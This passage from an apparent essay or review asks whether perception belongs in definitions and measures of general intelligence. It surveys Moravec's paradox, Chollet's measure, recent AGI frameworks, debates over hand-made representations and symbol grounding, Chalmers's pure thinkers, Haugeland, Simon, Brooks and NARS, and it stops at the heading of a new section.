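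*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes postponing perception as attractive because the usual tools of AI worked on their own. A semantic network, which represents knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, is simple enough to write on paper, and a team can use one without first building anything like a visual system. This is a good reason to work on other problems before perception, but a poor reason to think that perception has nothing to do with intelligence, especially if a person has quietly solved that problem for the machine by choosing the symbols.

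Yudkowsky argues that the first AI researchers assumed the senses were irrelevant to general intelligence. He grants that trying to do without them was not absurd. Evolution builds on what already exists, so human thought may rely on sensory circuits only because they were already there, whereas an engineer would have built something separate. But he thinks the researchers should have found out what those circuits contribute to thought, and then replaced them with something simpler that did the same job. He admits that the failure of the early programs proves little by itself, since they also lacked other human abilities, such as walking on two legs.

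Some researchers also expected perception to be easy. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned to have a significant part of a visual system built in one summer. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec reported that computers could match adults at intelligence-test problems or draughts fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is called *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution, arguing that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard because they are not yet very good at it.

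The same pattern was still visible in 2025, though less sharply. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 10 out of 10 for mathematics, but only 4 for visual processing and 6 for auditory processing. There were exceptions, such as speech transcription, where GPT-5 got all 4 available points. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

Moravec's paradox undermines the belief that researchers could leave perception for later because it was easy. It doesn't undermine the belief that perception is separate from intelligence, because a very hard problem can still be a separate one. Language models complicate the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both seeing and hearing but 8 points out of 10 for general knowledge, more than Yudkowsky's 2002 remarks would lead one to expect of a system without senses. However, they also gave it zero for reasoning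 about new problems, and it had learned from text that people with senses had written.

### What Chollet controls for

In Chollet's account, Block's table and an expert chess program have the same problem, which is that somebody else supplied their skill. He argues that developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its *priors* (what it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Block's table corresponds to what he calls a *skill program*, the finished product of an intelligent process, and the intelligence in this case belonged to the programmers.

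His measure of how far a task goes beyond experience is *generalisation difficulty*:

GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H, like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The top line is the length of the shortest program that turns the best simple solution for the training examples into one that also works in the test. If the training solution already works in the test, GD is 0. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails if the next point is −0.1 and is labelled true, so GD is above 0.

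Roughly, a system's score on a task is the task's generalization difficulty (GD) divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience, which Chollet measures on the same scale. His full version also adjusts GD for what each system starts with. Suppose two systems reach the required skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, each after experience of 0.5. One starts with priors of 0.1 and scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The other has a built-in program for finding objects, which raises its priors to 0.7, so it scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A better built-in visual system can therefore lower the score of a system that performs no better with it.

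Chollet distinguishes three kinds of innate ability. He sets aside the reflexes that help babies control their eyes and hands, as too specific to matter unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. He does not control for innate learning strategies, because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. He does control for innate knowledge about the world, above all the core knowledge of objects, space, number and agents. His theory fixes the input and output channels in advance, as a "situation space" and a "response space", which could be the sensors and motors of an animal or robot.

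But Chollet concedes that sensorimotor reflexes and knowledge of the world differ in degree more than in kind. His ARC puzzles require some core knowledge, including the ability to divide a grid into objects by colour and by which cells touch. That is almost exactly what Wang and colleagues call perception in their work on the same puzzles. So test-takers still need a certain amount of perception before they start, and Chollet says that systems with fewer priors are at a disadvantage. A language model that reads the grid as a line of digits and loses track of vertical bars may have this disadvantage.

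In 2019 Chollet described core knowledge as innate, though he allowed that psychologists had not settled exactly which assumptions are innate. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write instead that children acquire it very early, typically before the age of four. If children acquire it by looking at things and handling them, perception helped produce the knowledge the test relies on. ARC Prize nevertheless intends ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the puzzles, to test reasoning rather than perception.

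### Fairness, other species and several senses

Turing's remark about beauty contests appeals to fairness, and the appeal is stronger for people than for machines. A paralysed man who cannot hold a pencil may reason as well as anyone, and so may the geometer who loses her sight. A tester would be wrong to give either of them low marks for intelligence.

A blind person still perceives through touch and hearing, so her case is a reason not to require vision, but it does not show that intelligence can do without perception. Fairness alone also does not decide what belongs in a definition. Some people cannot form new memories after a brain injury, yet Hendrycks and colleagues keep memory on their list. Anyone who excludes sight for reasons of fairness but keeps memory must already believe that memory is part of intelligence and sight is not. That belief may be correct, but it needs its own argument.

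Comparing intelligence across species and machines is similarly difficult, because any test has to present its problem through some channel, even if the definition of intelligence names no particular sense. Chollet rejects a single scale for all minds and recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level from similar priors. He uses human tasks as the reference because they are the only range of tasks people can currently approach and assess meaningfully.

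He also notes that people readily call language and tool use intelligent in an animal, but not the camouflage of an octopus, although it is complex and highly adaptable. This camouflage is largely a matter of sensing and responding. If people overlook it because it is unlike anything they do, the same bias may partly explain why they leave perception out of intelligence.

The best reason to leave perception out of an account of general intelligence is that the same problem can arrive through different senses. For example, a person can count three flashes or three beeps. According to the theory of core knowledge, children's sense of small numbers applies to things they perceive through any sense, which suggests that part of counting does not depend on any particular sense. Counting could still require at least one sense, however.

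A problem may also be easier in one form than in another. Chollet cites research on the travelling-salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of points. When there are only a few points on a flat map, people find nearly the best route, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. He attributes this to perceptual strategies. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. If he is right, some of what looks like good reasoning on the map comes from using the visual system well, and anyone who leaves the senses out of an account of intelligence will attribute it to the wrong ability.

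### Definitions since 2023

Definitions of *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, differ in how they treat perception and physical ability. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), grades systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. It does not require physical tasks, since most definitions already focused on cognitive ones and robotics lagged behind. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a condition of AGI, although a body might turn out to be necessary for learning some things.

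Excluding physical tasks does not exclude every task that requires perception. Watching a film and explaining its ending, for example, is not a physical task, but it requires sight and hearing.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the results of human ability tests into broad abilities, and score ten abilities at 10 points each. The ten include visual and auditory processing but leave out touch and motor skill, because the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

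That principle is hard to apply consistently. Of the 10 points for visual processing, 4 are for perception, 3 for generating images and videos, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for scanning a complicated scene. The visual-reasoning points cover tasks like mentally rotating a shape, which many people would call reasoning. The auditory points include 3 for the system's synthetic voice, and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately counts towards speed, though a voice and a pointer both look very much like actuators.

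*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces this list back to an earlier one of 16 human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. It then sorts the ten domains of the AGI definition into two components of cognition. It assigns sight and hearing to neither, so it also leaves out the perception that the definition includes.

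The equal weights are open to question too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory. It would get 9 points from those two abilities, though a system that can't retain anything new may not be generally intelligent. Equal weights also mean that losing hearing lowers the total as much as losing all ability to reason about new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because nobody knows how important each ability is in an AI system. They warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten results.

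*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists ten faculties and proposes comparing a system with a sample of adults on each, but gives no total score. The first faculty is perception, and the second is generation, the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech, computer commands and the movements of a body or robot. The other eight are attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Shane Legg, whose 2007 formula had no term for perception, is a co-author.

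They separate generation from reasoning because they consider executing an action well partly independent of deciding which action to take. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They also count text as a separate sense for AI systems. People take in text through their eyes or fingers, but a language model receives it directly, in chunks that discard some information, which helps explain why such models have trouble with spelling. Counting text as a sense fits Chalmers's remark about text input, and it means that a language model without a camera still has one kind of perception.

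Burnell and colleagues add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one probably helps. They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature but do not cover them in detail, because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited the public to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, which did not include perception or generation.

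Other researchers give the senses and the body more weight. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) scores the generality of computer models in two halves, one for cognitive abilities, including vision, and one for sensory and motor abilities, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a goal called Physical AGI, which requires a system to act effectively across different tasks, surroundings and bodies, and to learn more when it doesn't know enough.

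| Account | Perception | Output | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950) | Only what reading requires | Typed text | To separate physical from intellectual capacities |
| Newell and Simon (1976) | Symbols must connect to objects, but the theory does not explain how | Symbol structures that can guide action | Manipulating symbols is enough for general intelligence |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | No separate term | Any signal from a fixed set | To avoid depending on particular senses |
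| Chollet (2019) | Omits reflexes; assumes the ability to find objects | Any response from a fixed set; in ARC, a grid | Built-in knowledge can produce skill without intelligence |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Counts where a non-physical task needs it | Physical tasks optional | Most definitions concentrate on cognitive tasks, and robotics lagged |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A tenth each for sight and hearing; no touch | Text, images, voice and pointer; no motor skill | To measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators |
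| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | One of ten faculties | Another of the ten, including movement | Weakness in any faculty probably rules out some tasks most people can do |
| *Structural Ranking* (2026) | Vision in the cognitive half; other senses in the sensory and motor half | Motor ability in the sensory and motor half | The body is central to human cognition |
| *Physical AI* (2026) | Necessary | Effective physical action necessary | The physical world is more than a place for testing intelligence |

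### A brilliant reasoner without sight or hearing

We can imagine a reasoner that has never seen or heard anything, but reads and writes text perfectly, knows as much as any scholar, and solves new problems better than anyone else. It could be a machine or a person who reads braille.

A system that takes in only text could do very well in Turing's game, and could even answer questions about sunsets if it had read about them. It also qualifies as a symbol system, though Newell and Simon give no way to score one. It could read ARC puzzles as digits and might solve them all. If it struggled because it had no notion of adjacent cells in two dimensions, its results would not show, under Chollet's rules, that it was less intelligent than a sighted solver, because the two would have different priors. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, its level would depend on how many of the chosen tasks involved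 pictures or sound.

In the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points together, but pictures and sounds also appear under other headings. Working memory includes 8 points for remembering images, sounds and combinations of the two. Induction is worth 4 points, half for puzzles drawn as pictures and half for the same kind of puzzle described in words. A machine that could not see or hear might still be able to produce images and a voice.

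| What the reasoner cannot do | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Perceive, scan and reason about images | 7 |
| Recognise speech, speech sounds, rhythm and music | 7 |
| Hold images, sounds and combinations of them in memory | 8 |
| Solve pattern puzzles drawn as pictures | 2 |
| Total | 24 |

That leaves at most 76 points, or 70 if it cannot produce images or a voice either. Some tests of long-term memory and speed also use pictures, films or voices, so the real figure would be lower. Sight and hearing therefore affect at least 30 of the 100 points, though the two headings named after them account for only 20. A deafblind university graduate would score well below 100, the mark for AGI, even though that standard describes a well-educated adult.

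Burnell and colleagues would give the reasoner a profile with a very low score for perception and perhaps smaller dips elsewhere, for example in social cognition, where a face or a tone of voice can carry the information. It is less clear how to interpret the low perception score, because the reasoner fits two of their descriptions. They write that a system below the human median on any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, but their footnote allows for intelligent behaviour without every sense.

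Under *Structural Ranking*, a reasoner that scored zero for sensory and motor abilities could get at most half the maximum generality score, and any deduction for vision in the other half would lower it further. A machine that could only read and write would not qualify as Physical AGI, while a deafblind person who cooks, travels and learns new crafts already does much of what Physical AGI is meant to do.

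## Arguments that perception cannot be detached from thinking

A reasoner who knows the world only through text is possible only if thinking can happen without most kinds of perception. Some philosophers and AI researchers believe thinking and perception are too closely connected for that, or at least too closely connected to be studied separately. Their reasons are quite different, so refuting one may not refute the others.

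### Who writes the description?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that AI researchers were leaving out the hard part of intelligence. They called this part *high-level perception*, meaning making sense of complex data at the level of concepts, from recognising an object to understanding a whole situation. They said researchers did this work themselves, by studying a problem and writing a near-optimal description of it by hand before the program started.

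One of their targets was BACON, a program that searched tables of numbers for scientific laws. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, lists Ohm's law, the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion among its rediscoveries. The basic method is simple. If two quantities rise together, the program divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It repeats this with the results until it finds something constant. Here is how that works with made-up figures for three planets:

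| | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the sun, D | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Time for one orbit, P | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D²/P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen these two columns, but Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare. Langley's program could detect and ignore irrelevant variables, which weakens the objection, but people had still decided what to measure and record as a variable.

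Their other main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies. To compare the solar system with an atom, it needs a list of statements about each. In a simplified version, the solar-system list could include the statements that the sun attracts the planet, the sun is heavier, the planet revolves around the sun, and the attraction and the weight difference cause the revolving. The atom's list would contain the same statements about a nucleus and an electron, except for the one about causes.

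The engine first pairs statements that use the same relation, such as "attracts". It throws out pairings that would match one thing with two others, or that match two statements without matching the things they are about. It ranks the remaining consistent sets by how connected their relations are and uses the highest-ranked one. Then it copies over whatever the atom's list lacks, here the guess that attraction and weight make the electron revolve.

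Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that whoever wrote such lists had already seen the analogy. A full description of the sun would include its colour, its age and much else, and somebody had picked the few facts that mattered. Programmers did not have to work this way. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests by starting from low-level descriptions of the figures, according to *The computational modeling of analogy making*, a 2002 review.

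Chalmers and colleagues argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, because the right description of a thing depends on what the description is for. For example, a person who knows a lot about DNA might describe it as two strands that separate when comparing it to a zip, but as stored instructions when comparing it to a computer program. They therefore also rejected the defence that a separate "representation module" could one day supply the Structure-Mapping Engine's lists.

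### A puzzle with letters

Douglas Hofstadter's group at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition studied this dependence in very small invented worlds, including one made of letter strings. The center gives the example "If abc changes to abd, then what does xyz change to?" In a harder puzzle, abc again changes to abd, but the string to change is mrrjjj.

In abc, each letter follows the one before it in the alphabet, and the change moves the last letter on by one. The string mrrjjj consists of one m, two r's and three j's. Moving the last group on by one letter gives mrrkkk, which is a sensible answer. But m, r and j are not neighbours in the alphabet, so this answer leaves out what makes abc a sequence. A solver who looks again at mrrjjj can find a sequence in the lengths of the groups, which are 1, 2 and 3. Increasing the last length by one gives 1, 2, 4, and the answer becomes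 mrrjjjj.

Someone who saw only mrrjjj would have little reason to describe it by its group lengths, 1-2-3. If abc had changed to cba instead, the answer would be jjjrrm, and the lengths would not matter. A module that described each string before comparing them would have no basis for including or omitting the lengths. It could include everything, but a complete description of any real scene would be endless, and the system would still have to choose the relevant parts.

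In Copycat, the program that Hofstadter and Mitchell describe in *The Copycat Project*, many small processes run at the same time. They group letters, find possible correspondences between strings and generate possible rules, and each uses the partial results of the others. When the program gets stuck, it can break up its old description and build a new one.

### Interacting parts are still parts

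Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, the team behind the Structure-Mapping Engine, replied a few years later in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They agreed that building descriptions and comparing them affect each other, but denied that this makes them a single process. Physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation as two interacting systems, even though they depend on each other constantly. A program can likewise build a rough description, compare it with another, use the result to improve the description, and compare again.

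Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS works this way. In one run, it had a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but no theory of heat. It searched its stored examples and found one in which liquid flows through a pipe until two pressures are equal. The Structure-Mapping Engine matched pressure with temperature, and PHINEAS generated the hypothesis that something also flows between the brick and the water. It then needed a counterpart for the pipe. Its stored knowledge classed a pipe as a kind of connection and included the fact that an immersed brick touches the water, so it used the contact between them. Finally, it tested whether the theory explained the observed temperatures.

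Forbus and colleagues call PHINEAS a solid refutation of the claim that separate modules cannot build their own representations flexibly. The program is good evidence that a comparison module can help build a description. But it started with a brick, some water and their temperatures already picked out, so it did only part of the work that Chalmers and colleagues had in mind.

Forbus and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues that at first seems to count against their view. People listed what an ambiguous figure had in common with either a three-pronged or a four-pronged figure. Those given the three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, and those given the four-pronged one said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues suggest that early vision finds some bumps without deciding which are prongs, that the comparison suggests a number, and that the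 visual system then checks the figure again. They add that nobody could see six prongs, so the first stage limits what a later comparison can do. This account fits the result, but so would a single process that did all of this together.

The best evidence Forbus and colleagues offer is Copycat itself. The program takes letters as input, not images of letters, so it never has to recognise an *a*. Its designers decided by hand which concepts could stand in for which others and how easily, and Forbus and colleagues point out that Chalmers and colleagues had condemned this sort of tailoring. Melanie Mitchell's own 1993 analysis of the program separates the parts that build representations from the parts that compare them. Copycat also cannot retrieve an old case from memory or learn from an analogy. Studies suggest that people rely on superficial resemblance much more when retrieving cases than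 when comparing them, and researchers who had insisted on a single process might have missed this difference.

So the claim that separation is impossible in principle is too strong. In the same paper, Chalmers and colleagues claimed more cautiously that a flexible model of cognition will probably need continual interaction between building representations and using them. Their opponents could accept that. The two sides are closer still if *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) is right that the same core processes of comparison operate in tasks from visual perception to conceptual change.

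The objection about who deserves the credit still holds, however, because a program that receives a good description has received part of the solution, whether or not another module could have produced it. Supplying ARC puzzles with ready-made lists of objects is a later example of the same problem.

### Symbols and what they refer to

Even a program that builds its own descriptions may not understand them. Stevan Harnad raised this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought a computer that only manipulates symbols was in the same position, even if people could interpret its symbols sensibly.

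Harnad argued that many researchers greatly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. They assumed that cognition was a self-contained module that could manipulate symbols by itself, and that engineers could later attach cameras and other devices to connect the symbols to those objects. In his proposal, a system first learns to recognise some categories from its senses and can then combine their names. For example, a system that recognises horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Language can thus extend a system's knowledge well beyond what it has sensed, but only if some of its words are already connected to the senses.

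Critics of language models have made similar arguments. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence because it could not connect its words to the world.

### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers, who co-wrote the 1992 critique of hand-made representations, later argued against requiring sensory grounding. The two positions are compatible because high-level perception organises information into concepts, and a system could in principle do this with information that did not come from the senses.

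Chalmers asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, sees nothing and cannot feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because his eyes and limbs could sense if circumstances allowed. Helen Keller was even further from one, since she could touch, taste and smell. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and expects that such a person would never learn to think.

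His argument is therefore about what is possible for any being. He starts with a machine that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. The case seems conceivable, and he holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such a reason and finds that most of the candidates come in a weak and a strong version:

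- The weak view of concepts is that some of them consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for *red*. The strong view is that all of them do, which is much less plausible for *two*.
- The weak view of reference is that some thoughts depend on a connection to the environment. To think about water, a person may need some link to actual water. The strong view would require such a link for the thought that two plus two is four.
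- The weak view of the body is that some thinking consists partly of bodily processes. The strong view is that all of it does.

Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and Chalmers finds the evidence for those versions poor. He admits that his arguments are quick and inconclusive, and researchers might still discover a hidden feature of thought that ties it to the senses.

A defender of Harnad could say that the example assumes what it should prove. If a machine's symbols for numbers are connected only to each other, something still has to make them stand for numbers, rather than being just marks manipulated by rules. Chalmers answers that abstract concepts may get their content from their role in a thinker's reasoning. A symbol for "and", for example, could mean *and* because of the inferences the thinker draws with it. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a role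 is enough to give a symbol meaning. It may well be enough in logic and arithmetic, where most of what there is to understand is relations.

Chalmers agrees that a pure thinker, which has no senses, could not think about everything. It could think about causes, laws, parts and its own existence, and form abstract scientific hypotheses. It could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, and probably not *walking* or *dancing* either. It also could not point to an object in front of it and think *that*. It might understand space as a mathematical structure but not as people experience it. The geometer who lost her sight at thirty is much better off, because she keeps what she learned while she could see.

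Chalmers's claim about language models is narrower than these claims about thought in general. He concludes that lacking senses other than text is not by itself a reason to deny that they can think or understand. He doesn't argue that they do think, and he leaves aside other possible reasons to deny it. He doesn't consider them pure thinkers, because they take in and produce text, so he compares them to a pure thinker that can also use language. Such a being could learn about Barack Obama from what people write, since their use of the name goes back to the man himself. If language models do think, their grasp of *red* will be incomplete.

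Chalmers also considers whether adding senses would improve a language model's answers to questions in text. He expects little or no improvement in a powerful model if the same information is available as both text and images, for example if someone spells out every image in the training data as text. A weaker model might do well with a picture but badly with the same picture in words or digits. Given this comparison, Chalmers is also unsure what counts as sensing. He tentatively suggests that a language model might be sensing if it handled the text version of an image file well enough.

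### Brain, body and the search for an interface

In *Mind Embodied and Embedded* (1995), John Haugeland argued against separating mind and body by asking what justifies treating part of a system as a separate component. His argument does not depend on what symbols mean. He took his test from Herbert Simon's work on complex systems. Under this test, a component interacts with the rest of the system only at *interfaces*, which he understood as points of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple.

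A loudspeaker passes this test. Its owner can replace it with one of another make, because the cable from the amplifier carries a signal that either speaker can use. If someone sawed the amplifier in half, the two halves would not be components in this sense, because too many connections would cross the cut.

Haugeland argued that the brain and body are not separate components, because the brain does not send simple instructions that any hand could carry out in its own way. When a person types the letter A, the nerve signals that move a finger to the key have to suit the length of that finger, the strength of its muscles and the shape of its joints. The same signals would probably not type an A with somebody else's hand. On this view, it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone. Haugeland extended the argument to the world outside the body. A driver can get to San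 Jose by choosing the right road and following it, so the road supplies some of the guidance that a map in her head would otherwise have to provide.

One weakness of the typing example is that a typist who hurts her finger can use another one, or dictate the word to a friend, so part of her intention does not depend on the muscles that usually carry it out. Haugeland could answer, perhaps correctly, that this only moves the interface into the brain. But an interface there would still separate choosing a word from moving a finger.

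### Simon's rooms and cubicles

Simon's own work contains a better reply. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts affect each other much more weakly than the things inside each part affect one another. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles in one room are at 24 and 16 degrees, and those in the other are at 14 and 6, so the rooms average 20 and 10. Every hour, the difference between the cubicles in each room halves, while the difference between the two averages shrinks by only 1%. After five hours, the cubicles in each room differ by a quarter of a degree, but the room averages still differ by about 9.5. Someone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour can almost ignore the other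 room. A prediction for the next week must include the other room, but only its average temperature, because the difference between its cubicles will have disappeared long before then.

Heat passes through the walls everywhere, so they are not interfaces in Haugeland's strict sense, but the rooms are still worth studying separately. Perception and thought might be related in the same way, with very fast exchanges within each and slower, summarised exchanges between them. A psychologist who knew which equation a student had read could then explain how she spent ten minutes working on it, without tracing the signals from her eyes.

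Perception is harder to separate from thinking when someone catches a ball. The player's movements change what she sees, and what she sees changes her movements, all within a second or so. There is no slower stage of thinking for perception to pass a summary to. Haugeland's argument is therefore much stronger for skilled movement than for algebra. Neither he nor Simon could settle by definition alone where most intelligent behaviour lies between the two. That requires measuring how strong the connections between perception, thinking and movement are, and how fast they work.

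Simon observed that an ant's path across a beach is complex mostly because the beach is, and in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he suggested that people too are fairly simple systems in complicated surroundings. To make this plausible, he drew the line between thinker and environment very far in, proposing that a person's store of memories be treated as part of the environment to which her thinking adapts. Haugeland drew almost the opposite lesson from the ant, that intelligence lies in the creature and its surroundings together.

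### Robots that consult the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots to try to show that perception and action need no separate reasoner between them. The robots described in his paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) had layers that each connected sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places it could detect. Each layer worked without a central description of the room. The robot used the world as its own model, in Brooks's phrase, because it could look again whenever it needed information.

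Brooks also objected to hand-made descriptions. A program that is told only that people can sit and stand on chairs may solve a puzzle about reaching a banana, but the programmer has already left out everything else about the chair. Brooks considered this abstraction the essence of intelligence, and held that anyone who builds a robot with real senses has to deal with it. Like Moravec, he argued from evolution that moving and sensing are the hard part, and he expected reasoning to be fairly simple to add once they were in place.

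David Kirsh replied in the same year, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, that looking again helps only if the answer is there to be seen. A robot can avoid a wall without any concept of a wall, but a person who saves money for a journey next year, or wonders what an absent friend would think, is responding to something that is not in front of her. Such activities seem to need internal representations, and Kirsh did not expect that adding more layers of the kind Brooks used would produce them. Brooks's robots showed that a machine could do more without a central model than many people had expected, but they did not show that it could do everything without one.

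Benjamin Spiegel's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) assesses recent AI models in light of the idea that intelligence comes from acting in the world. Developers often make these models more general by joining components for text, images and sound. Spiegel thinks this is the wrong starting point, because it assumes a division into channels that people made for their own purposes. He would start with a system that interacts with its surroundings and let separate ways of handling words or pictures develop from that. He also points out that repairing a car or untying a knot is not a problem about symbols, so a system that cannot do such things lacks some generality.

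This last point depends on whether the definition of general intelligence includes physical tasks, and existing accounts disagree about that. As for the order of development, Chalmers mentions experiments in which researchers adapted the internal representations of text-only models for action with a body, using brief further training, which he considers surprisingly easy. The experiments do not show that the adapted systems can untie a knot, but they suggest that text can provide a good part of what a body would have taught, although people with bodies wrote the text.

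### Perception as a kind of reasoning

Pei Wang's group agrees with Brooks that perception is active and continuous with the rest of cognition, but draws a different conclusion about how to build a machine. *A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition* (Wang, Hahm and Hammer, 2022) describes how the group has begun to add vision to NARS, a reasoning system that originally accepted only sentences in a formal language.

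They make three claims about perception. It is *subjective*, because what a system perceives depends on its concepts, goals and memory as well as on the signal. It is *active*, because a system learns how things look by moving, directing its attention and noticing what changes. It is *unified* with cognition, because both use the same memory and rules of inference. They therefore object to a vision module that passes a reasoner only the label "dog" when it detects a dog, because the reasoner would lose all the other visual information.

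A small experiment with images of handwritten digits shows how this works. During training, NARS looks at a bright spot in an image of a 1 and selects a small patch around it that contains a vertical line of three bright pixels. At about the same time, it receives a signal that this is a 1. Its rule of induction, which it would also use to connect two abstract events, produces the belief that this pattern predicts a 1. A single observation is weak evidence, so the belief gets a confidence of only 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same three pixels appear in a different image, NARS uses its rule of deduction to conclude "this is a 1" with a confidence of 0.405. It collects such conclusions from different patches until the evidence is strong enough to press the button for that digit.

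NARS did well at recalling images it had seen and at classifying new images when there were only two digits to tell apart. It did worse at classifying new images of all ten, perhaps because it treats a pattern moved by one pixel as a new pattern. The group also tuned the system's settings for each test. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary rules of inference can perform some simple perceptual tasks. It is much weaker evidence that this is a good approach to vision, and the group expects neural networks designed for images to do better.

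Wang, Hahm and Hammer also had to add a store that preserves the positions of the pixels and a mechanism that chooses where to look for their experiment. They accept that perception is somewhat modular, and they describe the difference between perception and cognition as mostly one of quantity. But a gradual difference can still be large, and researchers can study the two ends of a scale separately without knowing exactly where the middle is.

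Although they think perception and cognition are one process, they built the general reasoning system first and left vision until later. They believe that the design of perception depends heavily on the reasoning core, while the core depends much less on perception. Brooks held nearly the same view of perception but started with sensors and motors, so believing that perception and cognition are continuous does not settle which an engineer should build first.

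### Which question each argument answers

The dispute over hand-made representations is mainly about how to measure a system's intelligence. If a person has already picked out the relevant objects and relations, the system's score partly reflects that person's work. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter make a more ambitious claim about what thinking consists of. They argue that perceiving and thinking are one process, but by perceiving they mean forming concepts, so their claim does not imply that an intelligent system needs eyes or ears.

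If a symbol has meaning only while it stays connected to the senses, Harnad's argument is that perception is part of what constitutes thinking. If an earlier connection is enough, the argument is only that thinking needs perception to develop. Pure thinkers, beings that think without ever having had senses, are meant as counterexamples to both claims. They don't help us measure intelligence, because a being without inputs or outputs could be a brilliant mathematician and no test would reveal it.

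Haugeland's argument is about what constitutes a mind, but it indirectly affects measurement too. If there is no sensible place to divide the brain from the body, neither can be tested without the other. Near-decomposability still allows approximate measurement, at least for tasks in which perception finishes early enough to leave time for thought.

Brooks and Spiegel mostly argue about development, or what a machine must do first to become intelligent. Brooks also makes a claim about constitution when he denies that intelligence needs a central reasoner. The NARS group's view that perception and reasoning are the same kind of process is about constitution too. But the group chose to build the reasoning core first, which means it expects a machine to become somewhat intelligent before it can see.

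## Experiments on the border between seeing and thinking

Psychologists can test part of the claim that perceiving and reasoning are one process. If the claim is true of people, changing what someone believes should change what they see, much as it changes what they infer. If they keep seeing the same thing whatever they believe, there may be a natural place to divide perception from the rest of the mind. Philosophers call such a place a *joint*, from the phrase "carving nature at its joints".

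### Lines that still look unequal

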